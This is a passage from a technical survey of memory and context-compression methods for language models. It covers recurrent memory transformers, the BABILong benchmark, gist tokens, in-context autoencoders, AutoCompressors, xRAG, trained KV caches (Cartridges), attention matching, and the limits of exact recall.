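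This operation can replace a stored value. If the matrix stores "SQLite" under a key that means roughly "the project's database", writing "PostgreSQL" under the same key subtracts the old value. This works only if the model has been trained to produce similar keys for the passages that mention each database.

Rodkin and colleagues tested this by giving models a stream of key-value pairs with repeated keys and asking for the latest value. After training on 50 pairs, ARMT remained accurate through 500 updates. RMT and Mamba, a recurrent network designed as an alternative to the transformer, got slightly worse beyond their training lengths. When every key was different and the models had to remember all the pairs, ARMT stored more pairs than Mamba with a state of the same size.

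The model still has to pass memory from one segment to the next in order. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) identifies this as a benefit because the number of sequential computing steps grows with the number of segments, whereas in an ordinary transformer it depends only on the number of layers. But processing segments in order also makes it hard to use a GPU fully, a problem that *Diagonal Batching Unlocks Parallelism in Recurrent Memory Transformers for Long Contexts* (2025) aims to solve.

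### BABILong

Much of the same team built *BABILong* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for very long inputs. It takes 20 simple reasoning tasks from an older test called bAbI and scatters their facts through the text of old books. In the first task, QA1, a single fact answers the question. For example, "Mary traveled to the office" is enough to answer where Mary is. QA2 needs two facts and QA3 needs three, and their order matters. If Mary picks up the milk and then walks to the hallway, the milk is in the hallway. Other tasks involve counting, lists or negation. Adding more book text can extend the inputs to any length, and the published sets go up to 10 million tokens.

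The general-purpose models of 2024 did poorly. On QA1, GPT-4 stayed above 85% up to 16,000 tokens, and Gemini 1.5 Pro up to 64,000. With two facts hidden in filler, they all fell below 85%. Text search reached about 60% on QA1 at any length but failed on QA2 and QA3, because the sentence about Mary walking to the hallway doesn't resemble a question about milk, and because the search lost the order of the sentences. Kuratov and colleagues say they didn't optimize this search, so its scores are weak evidence against text memory in general.

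RMT and ARMT, both built on the 137-million-weight GPT-2, did much better after training on texts of up to 16,000 tokens. RMT kept working at 11 million tokens, but its accuracy beyond the training length varied between training runs. It took about 19 seconds to process a million tokens on one GPU. ARMT answered 79.9% of QA1 questions correctly at 50 million tokens and still performed well on the harder tasks at 10 million.

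The main objection to this comparison is that the recurrent models had trained on the test's tasks. Kuratov and colleagues trained a separate RMT for each task on 10,000 examples, while GPT-4 and Gemini received only instructions and a few examples in the prompt. The tasks also use a small set of names and objects, and Kuratov and colleagues concede that a trained model can quickly learn which words give away a fact. To check the effect of training, they trained GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B on 1,000 examples of QA1. Both models improved greatly, and their accuracy became about the same at every length they could read, but they still trailed the recurrent models. Mamba, trained in the same way as RMT, matched it on QA1 and beat both recurrent transformers on QA3.

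So the benchmark supports a claim about length: a small trained model can find and keep a known kind of fact across millions of tokens. It says little about an agent's memory, because an RMT trained on QA1 learns what to keep from thousands of examples of the same question. Nobody can train on the questions that a developer will ask next month. (Researchers later used BABILong to test Titans as well, with results that a later section covers.)

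### Both lines after 2024

The model sizes in these experiments, and the systems they beat, are now out of date. Context windows have since reached hundreds of thousands or even millions of tokens (*KV-Fold*, 2026), so the ability to read a long input is no longer rare. Researchers still use both ideas, but often in a different form.

*Extending LLM Context via Associative Recurrent Memory* (2026) added ARMT to SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million weights. In one set of tests, the version with memory scored below the same model without it at every length reported:

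| Length in tokens | Exact match without ARMT | Exact match with ARMT |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 0.795 | 0.769 |
| 1,000–2,000 | 0.790 | 0.705 |
| 2,000–4,000 | 0.736 | 0.698 |
| 4,000–6,000 | 0.685 | 0.630 |

These lengths are short enough for ordinary attention, so a recurrent memory can help little here, but the scores do measure how much adding one lowers performance. Switching off the memory in any one of the first 16 layers changed the scores by less than 0.02. The memories in different layers may duplicate one another, or the model may hardly use them at these lengths.

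Other work tries to keep recurrent memories from overwriting themselves. *CoMeT* (2026) argues that many recurrent transformers lack gates to protect important old information from newer input. KV-Fold carries a pretrained model's own KV cache from one chunk to the next instead of using special memory vectors.

Lookup methods have moved toward frozen models. *TempoFit* (2026) gives a robot-control model a memory of earlier moments by storing keys and values from some of its layers. It finds the relevant ones by comparing current keys with stored keys, without adding weights. *Knowledge Capsules* (2026) inserts outside knowledge into attention as key-value pairs, so the model doesn't have to process it as text first.

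Fixed-size designs also compete with lookup on long contexts. Song, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Compressive and Scalable Recurrent Memory*, treat the past as samples of a continuous signal and compress it into a state of constant size. On contexts of 32,000 tokens and more, they report a 16-fold advantage in memory over Memorizing Transformers with the same number of weights. *Blending Complementary Memory Systems in Hybrid Quadratic-Linear Transformers* (2025) combines a fixed-size state with ordinary attention, which provides precise retrieval within a limited window.

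For agents, recurrent memory has partly returned to plain text. MemAgent reads a long input in chunks and carries a block of text from each chunk to the next, much as RMT carries vectors. A person can read and correct that block, but *Multi-Head Recurrent Memory Agents* (2026) argues that compressing a long enough input into a single block inevitably loses information.

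## Compressing a prompt into a few learned tokens

A recurrent memory rewrites its vectors as it reads. Starting in 2023, researchers also trained models to compress text such as a document or a set of instructions just once, into a few learned tokens that a program can save and use in place of the original. The compression ratio is the number of original tokens divided by the number of compressed tokens. Published ratios range from 2 to about 175, but they aren't directly comparable because a compressed token may be a single vector or a set of keys and values from every layer.

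### Gist tokens

Mu, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, added a new token to a model's vocabulary and placed $k$ copies of it between an instruction, such as "Translate this to French", and the text it applies to. They then changed the attention mask. If the instruction takes up positions 1 to $n$ and the gist tokens take up the next $k$, the rule is:

$$j \text{ can attend to } i \iff i \le j \ \text{ and not } (i \le n \text{ and } j > n+k)$$

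The gist tokens can attend to the instruction, but later tokens can't, so information about the instruction reaches the answer only through the gist tokens' keys and values. During training, gradients from errors in the answer flow back along this path and adjust the weights so that the gist positions collect what the answer needs. Attention already gathers information from earlier tokens, so the model can compress the instruction without a separate network. Changing the attention mask takes about ten lines of code and adds no compute to ordinary instruction training.

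After training, the model processes a new instruction once, and the program saves only the gist tokens' keys and values from every layer. Earlier methods had to optimize a separate soft prompt by gradient descent for each new instruction.

With LLaMA-7B, one gist token worked about as well as ten. ChatGPT compared the gist model's answers with those of a model that saw the whole instruction, and a 50% win rate would mean equal quality. The gist model won 49.7% of comparisons on unseen instructions similar to its training data and 45.8% on instructions written by people. Gisting sometimes lost exact wording. For example, a gist version of FLAN-T5-XXL answered "Culture" when the instruction offered the category "Arts & Culture".

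The reported compression ratio of 26 comes from the handwritten instructions, which averaged only 26 tokens. Gisting cut computation by 40% compared with processing the instruction every time, but by only 0.11% compared with reusing an ordinary saved cache of it. The main benefit was space, since 26 times as many prompts fit in the same storage.

### The in-context autoencoder

*In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model* (Ge, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes how to compress text into vectors that the original language model can read without fine-tuning, whereas a gist model has to be fine-tuned to read its own gist tokens. The encoder is a copy of the original model with a LoRA adapter. It reads up to 512 tokens of text followed by 128 learned memory tokens, and its outputs at those 128 positions become the "memory slots". The frozen original model is the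 decoder, and it takes the slots as input vectors in place of the text.

Training begins with two tasks. In one, the decoder must reproduce the original text $c$ from the slots $m$. In the other, it must predict the text $o$ that came next:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda \log P(c \mid m) - (1-\lambda)\log P(o \mid m)$$

Reconstruction pushes the encoder to keep everything, while continuation pushes it to keep information that helps predict the text that follows. Values of $\lambda$ between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best. Ge and colleagues then fine-tuned the encoder on 240,000 examples, each containing a text, a request about it and an answer written by GPT-4.

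The decoder could reproduce normal prose almost perfectly in passages of up to 300 tokens, but it made more errors in passages longer than 400 tokens. Random tokens were nearly impossible to restore. Reconstruction became much worse with 64 or 32 slots, so Ge and colleagues consider compression ratios above 4 difficult.

GPT-4 also compared the answers Llama-2-7B-chat gave using the slots with those it gave using the original text. At a compression ratio of 4, the answers from the slots won 19.6% of comparisons and lost 45.4%. At a ratio of 2, they won 22.0% and lost 22.2%.

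The slots compare more favorably with plain text. Against a GPT-4 summary of the same length (128 tokens), they won 34.1% of comparisons and lost 17.6%. However, the encoder had trained on many similar examples, and equal length in tokens does not mean equal storage.

In a speed test with 2,048-token inputs, compressing the text and then answering took less than a third of the time needed to answer from the full text. Compression took almost half of that reduced time, so answering repeated questions from saved slots would be about six times as fast as reading the full text each time.

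### AutoCompressors

*Adapting Language Models to Compress Contexts* (Chevalier, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) extended the Recurrent Memory Transformer (RMT) to longer documents. Its AutoCompressor compresses a segment of up to 2,048 tokens into 50 summary vectors, a ratio of about 40. RMT would replace these vectors after the next segment, but an AutoCompressor keeps them all and places them before every later segment. The 30,000-token example session would produce about 750 vectors.

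The model is trained with ordinary next-token prediction, so a summary is useful if it improves predictions in later segments. Chevalier and colleagues randomly varied the segment lengths, which helped the model compress short passages. They also stopped gradients after two compression steps, which saved GPU memory without hurting the results.

Their Llama-2 version had a perplexity of 5.40 on the last 2,048 tokens of a document with no earlier context. With the preceding 6,144 tokens compressed into 150 vectors, perplexity fell to 5.07. A full-attention model trained on the same data reached 5.06 with the nearest 512 earlier tokens in plain text, and 4.76 with all 6,144. On this measure, the 150 vectors helped about as much as the nearest 512 tokens of text.

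A retrieval test with a smaller model produced similar results. Ten retrieved passages of 512 tokens, compressed to 50 vectors each, improved perplexity by 3.74%. Ten plain passages of 50 tokens improved it by 2.60%, and ten full passages, which a slower method processed separately, improved it by 8.30%. The vectors beat an equal number of text tokens but provided less than half the benefit of the full passages.

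### xRAG: one vector per document

*xRAG* (2024) takes the vector that a search system already keeps for each passage and feeds it to the language model in place of the text. A small network, the projector, converts the vector into the format of the model's word embeddings. Each retrieved passage then takes one position in the prompt, whereas the passages in the tests averaged about 175 tokens as text. The search model and the language model stay frozen.

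The projector first trains on a paraphrasing task, in which the language model must write out the passage from its single vector. It then trains on questions with two objectives: to produce the right answer and match the probabilities the same language model assigns when it reads the full text.

Across seven scores from six tasks, Mistral-7B averaged 36.5 without retrieval, 42.5 with xRAG and 43.6 with the full passage. The larger Mixtral-8x7B averaged 46.9 with xRAG and 46.2 with the full passage. These averages don't show that one vector contains nearly everything in a passage, because some retrieved passages were misleading, and a model that draws less on each passage is harmed less by bad ones. The full text lowered Mixtral's score on TriviaQA, for example. On HotpotQA, whose questions need several reasoning steps, xRAG gave Mistral only about 60% of the improvement that the full passage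 gave.

| Method | Ratio | What trains | Reported training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gist tokens | up to 26 | The whole model | About 7 hours on four A100 GPUs for LLaMA-7B |
| In-context autoencoder | 4 | Adapter and memory tokens | 230,000 updates of 256 examples on eight A100s |
| AutoCompressors | about 40 | The whole model (OPT), or an adapter and summary tokens (Llama-2) | 2 billion tokens (OPT) or 15 billion (Llama-2), on one A100 |
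| xRAG | about 175 | The projector | Paraphrasing stage, then 955,000 examples |

### One vector at the input, or activations at every layer

The last three methods in the table produce soft tokens, which enter the model as input to its first layer. A gist token is saved as a key and a value for every layer. In LLaMA-7B, that is $2 \times 32 \times 4{,}096 = 262{,}144$ numbers, compared with 4,096 for a soft token, so one gist token takes as much storage as 64 soft tokens.

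The difference is smaller in newer models whose query heads share keys and values. With Llama-3.1-8B and a ratio of 4, the example session would take 0.98 GB as gist tokens and 61 MB as soft tokens, compared with 135 KB as a transcript. Even at AutoCompressor's ratio of 40, the soft tokens would need about 45 times as much disk space as the text they replace. Compression therefore saves processing time and room in the context window, but not disk space.

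Soft tokens need a short prefill, and each then occupies as much GPU memory as any other token. The storage saving matters most for large collections. Chevalier and colleagues calculate that summary vectors for 10 billion tokens of text take 5 TB, while the complete attention states would take 3,276 TB. About a factor of 10 comes from storing fewer tokens, and a factor of 64 from storing one vector per token instead of every layer's keys and values.

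### Why gisting failed on longer texts

*Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting* (Petrov, Sandler and colleagues, 2025) tested gist tokens on texts averaging 163 to 3,475 tokens. Gisting still worked on short instructions but lost much of its accuracy on these longer texts. It performed poorly even with as many gist tokens as text tokens, when the model only had to copy.

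A much simpler method usually did better. Average pooling takes each group of $r$ neighboring tokens and replaces their activations in layer $\ell$ with the mean:

$$\tilde c_j^{\,\ell} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=(j-1)r+1}^{jr} c_i^{\,\ell}$$

The compression step has no trained weights, although Petrov and colleagues did fine-tune the model to read the averages.

Petrov and colleagues traced gisting's weakness to three causes. Normally, a question's tokens in layer 5 attend to layer 4's output for the text. With gisting, layer 5 first has to gather that information at the gist positions, so the question's tokens can't use it until layer 6. The same weights also have to both compress the text and answer questions about it. Finally, in a long text, it is hard to focus a gist token's attention on its own small part. They prove that if the weights and position vectors have bounded size, the gap between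 the largest attention weight and the next largest shrinks toward zero as the text grows.

Their method, GistPool, addresses each cause. It moves the gist activations down one layer before the model reads them and trains a separate set of weights for compression. It also spreads the gist tokens evenly through the text and lets each one attend only to a few nearby groups. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers, as judged by Gemini 1.5 Flash, for Gemma 2 9B at a ratio of 10:

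| Input to the model | FairytaleQA | RACE | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 18.2 | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| GistPool | 38.2 | 8.2 | 22.4 |
| Average pooling | 57.6 | 18.0 | 41.6 |
| Gist tokens | 72.8 | 29.0 | 57.2 |
| No text | 71.8 | 24.8 | 65.6 |

On two of the three datasets, the original gist tokens did no better than giving the model no text. GistPool did far better, but still led to about twice as many errors as the full text. These models were also trained on the same dataset they were tested on, whereas an agent's memory would constantly have to handle text unlike its training data. In a separate test at a compression ratio of 5, a GistPool model trained on SQuAD had a 19.8% error rate on NarrativeQA, compared with 16% for a model trained on NarrativeQA.

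### UniGist: training without chunks

*UniGist* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a different problem in methods that read a long text chunk by chunk. Within each chunk, the model can see the most recent tokens uncompressed, and these are usually enough to predict the next word, so training does little to teach it to use the compressed tokens from earlier chunks. In a trained model of this kind, attention stayed mostly inside the current chunk, and predictions were worst at the start of a chunk, where there was little uncompressed text. Chevalier and colleagues had suspected the same weakness in AutoCompressors.

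UniGist removes the chunks from training and inserts a gist token after every four text tokens. Each token can attend only to 128 special tokens at the start of the sequence, all earlier gist tokens and a window of about 128 recent text tokens, so it depends on gist tokens for text before that window. A larger window weakened the compression because the model could again rely on nearby text.

Deng and colleagues also had to make this pattern fast. GPUs compute attention in blocks of 64 or 128 tokens and save time only when they can skip a whole block. With a gist token in every group of four tokens, the GPU could not skip any block. UniGist therefore moves all gist tokens to the end of the sequence for the computation and applies the mask using their original positions.

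UniGist's training used 16 billion tokens of long text and 1 billion tokens of instruction data. On HELMET, a collection of long-context tasks, UniGist averaged 60.4 with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 61.4 for a full-attention model trained on the same instruction data and 63.9 for the original model. Activation Beacon, an earlier gist method, scored 51.8, and AutoCompressors scored 33.6. On synthetic recall tasks, UniGist scored 91.3 and the original model 99.3. UniGist is a large improvement over the methods of 2023, but its compression ratio is much lower than those claimed for most of them.

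### Compressing before or after the question

All the compressors above process a text independently of any question about it. Petrov and colleagues contrast this with query-dependent compression, which may fit more of the relevant information into the same space but has to compress the text again for each new question. xRAG lies partly between the two, since the question determines which passages the system retrieves but doesn't change their vectors.

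The timing of compression also affects how to count the computation it requires. The survey *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (Gou, 2026) separates work done in advance from work done while a user waits, so that a system can't look efficient merely because it moved its computation into the background. A compressor that runs before the question has to process the whole session at least once, which is worthwhile only if someone later asks about the session.

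An agent that deletes its transcript has to compress it before seeing the question, so deciding what to keep involves guessing what will matter, as it does when taking notes. If the agent keeps the transcript, it can wait for the question and then extract only the relevant sentence, such as one about PostgreSQL, but it has to read the session again.

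## Caches trained to replace a document

Gist tokens and similar methods train a compressor once and then apply it to any text. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a small KV cache for one text, such as a patient's file or a codebase, and loads it whenever someone asks about that text. The cache, called a Cartridge, has the same form as the cache of a prompt with $p$ tokens. Gradient descent adjusts the cached keys and values directly, while the model's weights stay frozen.

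### Self-study and context distillation

The obvious way to train such a cache is to have the model predict the document token by token. A cache trained like this let the model recite a company's annual report almost perfectly, in 107 times less memory than the full cache. But the model then did badly on questions that asked for anything other than recitation. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore use a procedure called self-study:

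1. A program picks a chunk of the text, 512 to 4,096 tokens long, and a generic instruction, for example to ask a question about the chunk or to request a summary.
2. The model reads both and writes a question or request.
3. The same model, now without the instruction, reads the chunk and the question and writes an answer.
4. The program runs the frozen model over this conversation twice, once with the chunk in view and once with only the small cache, and changes the cache to bring the two sets of predictions closer together.

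The last step is context distillation: training a model that can't see a text to predict what the same model predicts when it can. The loss is

$$\min_{Z}\ \sum_{(x,\,\tilde c)}\ \sum_{i} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(F(\cdot \mid \tilde c,\, x_{<i})\ \Big\|\ F_Z(\cdot \mid x_{<i})\Big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_w P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

Here $\tilde c$ is the chunk, $x$ the conversation, $F$ the frozen model and $F_Z$ the same model with the trainable cache $Z$. The KL divergence measures how far the second distribution over next tokens $w$ is from the first, and is zero when they are identical. Matching whole distributions worked better than training on the written answers alone. On MTOB, a test of translation from Kalamang, a language with few speakers, this change raised the chrF score from 24.9 to 33.5. chrF measures overlap in short character sequences.

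How well a trained cache works also depends on its initial values. On LongHealth, a set of questions about long patient records, caches initialized with random vectors reached 29.9% accuracy, compared with 55.3% for caches initialized with the keys and values of the document's first $p$ tokens.

### Savings and training cost

Eyuboglu and colleagues matched the quality of the full text with 38.6 times less memory on average across their benchmarks. The reduction was about 10-fold on LongHealth and up to 100-fold on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. Peak throughput was 26.4 times as high because many more users' caches fit on one GPU, so a single user on an otherwise idle GPU would gain much less.

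Since self-study works on chunks, the document can also exceed the context window. For MTOB, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a cache on a 484,000-token grammar book for a Llama model with a 128,000-token window. The model scored 11.0 chrF points higher with the cache than with the first 130,000 tokens of the book, and matched its score with a 60,000-token version that people had cut down to the relevant parts.

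They also trained LoRA adapters for comparison. At about 0.6 GB on MTOB, the cache scored 4.5 chrF points higher than the adapter. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test unrelated to the document, accuracy fell from 54.7% to 45.3% as the adapter grew, but only to 54.3% as the cache grew.

Training took about 30 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, or four GPU-hours, for the 8-billion-weight model. Zweiger, Fu and colleagues (2026) replicated the method with a 4-billion-weight model in *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching*. They needed about 5 GPU-hours for a 7,000-token story and 15 for 60,000 tokens of patient records.

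### One cache per document

A program can place two trained caches one after the other, as if the model had read both documents. Eyuboglu and colleagues did this with pairs of annual reports and found that the model predicted answers about both companies better with two caches than with one cache or truncated text. The comparison was easy to win because both alternatives lacked part of the evidence.

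*Cartridges at Scale* (Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert, 2026) tested caches of 20 patient records, each compressed 20-fold. When they loaded only the relevant patient's cache, the model answered 73.6% of questions correctly. With all 20 caches loaded, accuracy fell to 26.0%, below the 37.5% it scored with no records.

The remedy is to train the caches together. A quarter of the training examples include the relevant cache alongside others that the model has to ignore. The program keeps some of the caches on the GPU and swaps the rest in from disk, so the collection can be larger than GPU memory. After this training, accuracy was 79.0% with the right cache alone and 77.8% with all 20. One shared cache for the whole collection did worse, with 72.6% accuracy at its largest size.

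How far a document can shrink depends heavily on what is in it. These are the scores when the model has the right document's cache:

| Input to Qwen3-8B | Patient records | Stories | Financial reports | IT support notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 37.5 | 43.6 | 2.9 | 21.1 |
| Full text | 87.4 | 82.5 | 66.8 | 74.7 |
| Cache, ratio 2 | 81.1 | 78.6 | 62.7 | 75.8 |
| Cache, ratio 20 | 78.9 | 77.6 | 45.0 | 75.0 |
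| Cache, ratio 100 | 77.3 | 76.4 | 23.0 | 74.7 |

Scores collapse on the financial reports, which contain tables of numbers. Self-study may be part of the reason. Hardalov and colleagues found that the original procedure produced questions mostly about the prose and neglected figures in tables. They improved coverage by having a larger model write 20 varied questions at a time, but training still does little to preserve a detail that no question covers, such as a 32-character access key in the middle of a work session.

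For larger collections, Hardalov and colleagues use ordinary text search to decide which caches to load. On patient records, this performed as well as a system that retrieves text passages, while adding 2,673 tokens to the prompt instead of 9,860. Retrieving text passages scored slightly higher (73.2 against 71.0) on the IT notes, where the answers quote exact wording.

### Prompts that have nothing to do with the document

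*Cartridges++* (Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) found that loading a trained cache harms a model's responses to prompts unrelated to the cached document. The MMLU result above had suggested little harm, but this test was more thorough. With a document's cache loaded, Qwen and Gemma models were less accurate on unrelated knowledge questions and instructions, and they sometimes invented a quotation from the document to justify an unrelated answer. Irrelevant documents in plain text also distracted the models, but less than the trained caches did.

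Self-study contains only conversations about the document, so training never penalizes a cache for worsening answers to unrelated questions. The models also tended to answer questions about the document even when the document didn't contain the evidence.

Laguna and colleagues propose two fixes. One mixes general prompts into the training data and trains the cache to match what the model predicts for them without any document. Making these prompts 1% of the data helped substantially, and 5% recovered much of the lost ability with little or no drop in performance on document questions. Much larger shares made the cache worse at answering those questions.

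The other fix leaves the cache unchanged and adds a router. The router compares each prompt with the ten most similar self-study questions and loads the cache only if they are close enough. It accepted over 90% of relevant prompts and rejected over 90% of unrelated ones. Accepted prompts need a second prefill with the cache loaded.

Routing suits a question-answering service better than it suits an agent. The request "Commit these changes" doesn't resemble a question about an old session, so a router might well leave out the cache that holds the developer's preference for one-line commit messages.

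### Compact caches without training for each document

Zweiger and colleagues avoid gradient descent altogether. Their method, attention matching, replaces the $T$ keys and values of each attention head, $k_j$ and $v_j$, with $t$ keys $c_i$, values $u_i$ and biases $\beta_i$. For a set of sample queries $q$, the small cache should satisfy two conditions (scaling omitted):

$$\frac{\sum_{j} e^{q\cdot k_j} v_j}{\sum_{j} e^{q\cdot k_j}} \approx \frac{\sum_{i} e^{q\cdot c_i+\beta_i} u_i}{\sum_{i} e^{q\cdot c_i+\beta_i}}, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{q\cdot k_j} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{t} e^{q\cdot c_i+\beta_i}$$

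The first condition preserves what attention reads from the document. The second preserves the document's total weight, which determines how much attention it gets relative to later tokens. The biases let one key count for many. Without them, 100 keys standing in for 5,000 would get too small a share of the attention.

The program gets sample queries by having the model repeat the document and recording the query vectors. It keeps the original keys that receive the most attention, then finds the biases and new values by least squares, which takes seconds.

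On 47 long texts from the LongBench v2 benchmark, chosen because the model needed the text to answer, Qwen3-4B scored 72.3% with the full cache, 70.2% with a cache a tenth the size, and 44.7% with a text summary of that same reduced size. On patient records, summaries did no better than giving the model no document. At a compression ratio of 50, attention matching also beat Cartridges on stories, although longer training might have changed that. Cartridges stayed ahead on patient records at a ratio of 100.

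Zweiger and colleagues compacted the cache of a summary to a tenth of its size. The compacted cache scored 55.0% on the stories, compared with 55.2% for the original summary and 71.1% for the full text. An agent could therefore keep a summary that people can read and correct, and derive a small cache from it.

*Still* (O'Neill, Sandomirsky and colleagues, 2026) trains a general compactor once for each model. In every layer, a small network with a fixed number of learned queries attends to the full cache and outputs compact keys and values in one pass. Training again uses context distillation, on about 120,000 questions about financial, literary, legal and programming texts. For Qwen3-4B, a compactor that outputs 128 slots adds about 1% to the model's weights. When summarizing legal cases, the model kept 94.9% of the benefit of an 8,000-token text and 59.3% of the benefit of a 128,000-token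 text.

### How often a document must be reused

If making a small cache costs $C$ seconds of GPU time, rereading the document costs $P$ and loading the small cache costs $L$, the work pays for itself after

$$N = \frac{C}{P-L}$$

questions. The estimates below take $L$ as zero and treat the H100 and H200 GPUs in these experiments as equal. For Cartridges, they combine Zweiger and colleagues' training times with the 3.1 seconds in which O'Neill and colleagues got a first token from Qwen3-4B after a 64,000-token prompt.

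| Method and model | Document | Making the cache | One rereading | Questions to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartridge, Qwen3-4B | 7,000 tokens | 5 hours | at most 0.34 s (scaled down) | over 50,000 |
| Cartridge, Qwen3-4B | 60,000 tokens | 15 hours | about 3.1 s | about 17,000 |
| Cartridge, Llama 8B | about 100,000 tokens | 4 hours | about 10 s (assumed) | about 1,400 |
| Attention matching, most accurate version | 60,000 tokens, Gemma 3 12B | 12 minutes | 7 s | about 100 |
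| Attention matching, fastest version | 60,000 tokens, Gemma 3 12B | 15 s | 7 s | 3 or 4 |
| Still, Qwen3-4B | 64,000 tokens | 6.8 s, including the first reading | 3.1 s | 3 |

The row for Still excludes the training of the compactor, which all documents share. The Cartridge rows differ so much partly because Zweiger and colleagues used the default training settings, which they say leave room for improvement. Even at the lowest of the three figures, the document has to be one that many people consult, such as a product manual or a large company's annual report.

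The baseline for all of these numbers is a fresh prefill. The main gain over a stored ordinary cache is space, as it was with gist tokens. In O'Neill and colleagues' test, Still reduced the retained cache from 9 GiB to 0.18 GiB.

### An agent's history

At Zweiger and colleagues' rates, turning a 30,000-token work session into a Cartridge would take 5 to 15 GPU-hours, while rereading it takes at most 1.5 seconds. A later session needs to read it only once, since ordinary prefix reuse covers the remaining model calls. Even at 5 GPU-hours, training would break even only after 12,000 later sessions, or about 33 years at one a day. Eyuboglu and colleagues suggest training at night on idle hardware, which lowers the price, but not by a factor of thousands.

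The history also grows every day, so a single cache for all sessions would need retraining after each new session. Training a separate cache for each session would leave the old ones unchanged, but Hardalov and colleagues showed that caches work together only after joint training. In their main experiments, every cache came from the same training pool. It is unclear whether a cache trained in March would still work alongside one trained in June.

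Their caches also gave the same accuracy in any order. That is convenient for patient records but awkward for a project that moved from SQLite to PostgreSQL, because the model may not be able to infer from the order of the caches which decision came later. The dates would have to be in the caches themselves.

The quick methods take little enough compute for an agent to use, but they lose accuracy when applied continually. O'Neill and colleagues ran Still chunk by chunk over a growing text. A compactor trained on 8,000 tokens scored 51.0% at 32,000 tokens and 1.5% at 128,000, after 128 rounds of compaction. One trained on 32,000 tokens scored 39.2% at 128,000. Exact retrieval remained weak under repeated compaction.

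Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Online KV Cache Compaction for LLM Agents*, tested agents that search for information over many turns, and shrank the cache of each finished turn to 20% of its size. For Qwen3.5-4B on the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark, applying attention matching right after each turn lowered accuracy from 46.0% to 31.3%. Waiting one turn and using the queries the agent actually produced in the meantime raised accuracy to 39.8%.

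Keeping the most-attended tokens and deleting the rest did even better after the same delay, at 44.0%. The biases and values that attention matching fits are only as good as its sample queries, and an agent's next turn provides a small sample. But the median run with deletion took 38 turns instead of 20, perhaps because the agent had to search again for information it had lost, and each extra turn uses some of the computation saved by the smaller cache.

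## What compressed tokens lose in exact recall and multi-step reasoning

A memory of limited size can return only so much random text. If it holds $b$ bits, it has at most $2^b$ possible states. Once the original text is gone, a model that always outputs its most likely next token produces a single string from each state. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens there are $V^L$ strings of length $L$, so if all of them are equally likely, the memory can reproduce at most this share:

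$$\frac{2^b}{V^L}$$

Each missing bit halves the largest share of strings that a memory can return correctly, so a memory that is ten bits too small returns at most one in 1,024, however good the model is.

A soft token for Llama-3.1-8B consists of 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. The model's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so a random token carries just under 17 bits:

$$L \le \frac{4{,}096 \times 16}{\log_2 128{,}256} \approx 3{,}860$$

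One vector can hold at most about 3,860 random tokens. The limit is higher for ordinary prose because the model can predict part of the text without the vector.

### One vector found by search

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how close a real model comes to this limit. They optimized a separate vector for each text instead of training a compressor. They placed a random vector before the text and adjusted it by gradient descent until the frozen model predicted the text. With Llama-3.1-8B, a single vector let the model recover 1,568 tokens from a book. The optimization took up to 5,000 steps, or 10 to 20 minutes on one A100 GPU for larger models and longer texts.

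The model would have predicted some of those tokens without the vector, which accounted for about 1,094 of them on average. With random words, which the model can't predict, the longest recoverable text was 792 tokens, about a fifth of the theoretical limit. Fan fiction published after the model's release gave the same results as the books, so the model was probably not reproducing its training data.

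A passage counts as "recovered" here if the model predicts over 99% of its tokens correctly when given the correct preceding tokens at every step. A 1,568-token passage can meet that standard with 15 wrong tokens, and a single wrong token would make an access key unusable. The vector also takes up 8,192 bytes on disk, about a quarter more than the text it replaces.

Ordinary learned compressors do far worse. The in-context autoencoder had trouble beyond four tokens per vector, and gist tokens fall even further short. In Llama-3.1-8B, one gist token's keys and values take up 1,048,576 bits, while the four tokens it might replace need at most 68, so lack of space can't explain the errors described below. A more likely reason is that a compressor has to produce its vectors in one pass, without checking whether the model can read them back, whereas the search corrects its vector thousands of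 times. An agent could spend minutes running the search on one important passage, but saving the passage as text is quicker and takes less space.

It is also unclear whether a vector found this way is useful for anything but recitation. For the same text, searches that started from different random vectors reached very different solutions, and points on the line between two solutions gave errors. Kuratov and colleagues suggest that this scatter could make it harder for a model to extract information from the vectors when using them as context. The cache trained to recite an annual report also did poorly on other questions about it.

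### Copying with a fixed-size state

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) states the counting argument as a theorem about models whose state doesn't grow with the input, such as Mamba and older recurrent networks. If the state is at least one bit too small to store the string, the model fails to copy more than half of all random strings. Adding weights doesn't help, because only the state carries information about the input.

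A transformer avoids the limit because its cache grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can copy random strings whose length is exponential in its number of attention heads. To find the next token, it looks up the last few tokens of its output in the original text and repeats whatever followed them there. Trained transformers appear to use the same method. One began to fail when a sequence of five or more tokens appeared twice in the input, because the lookup then had two possible matches.

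In practice, the fixed-size models failed well before they ran out of space. When Jelassi and colleagues trained models to copy strings of random letters, the best fixed-size model needed 100 times as many examples as the transformers to learn strings of up to 300 letters. After training on strings of up to 50 letters, the fixed-size models' accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually.

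Pretrained models showed the same gap. A transformer with 410 million weights was better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion at looking up one person's number in a phone book with 70 or more entries. The Mamba models were slightly better at predicting ordinary text, so this weakness did not show up in their perplexity. When Jelassi and colleagues made a passage less predictable by shuffling its words, the largest Mamba model could no longer copy 300 tokens at all.

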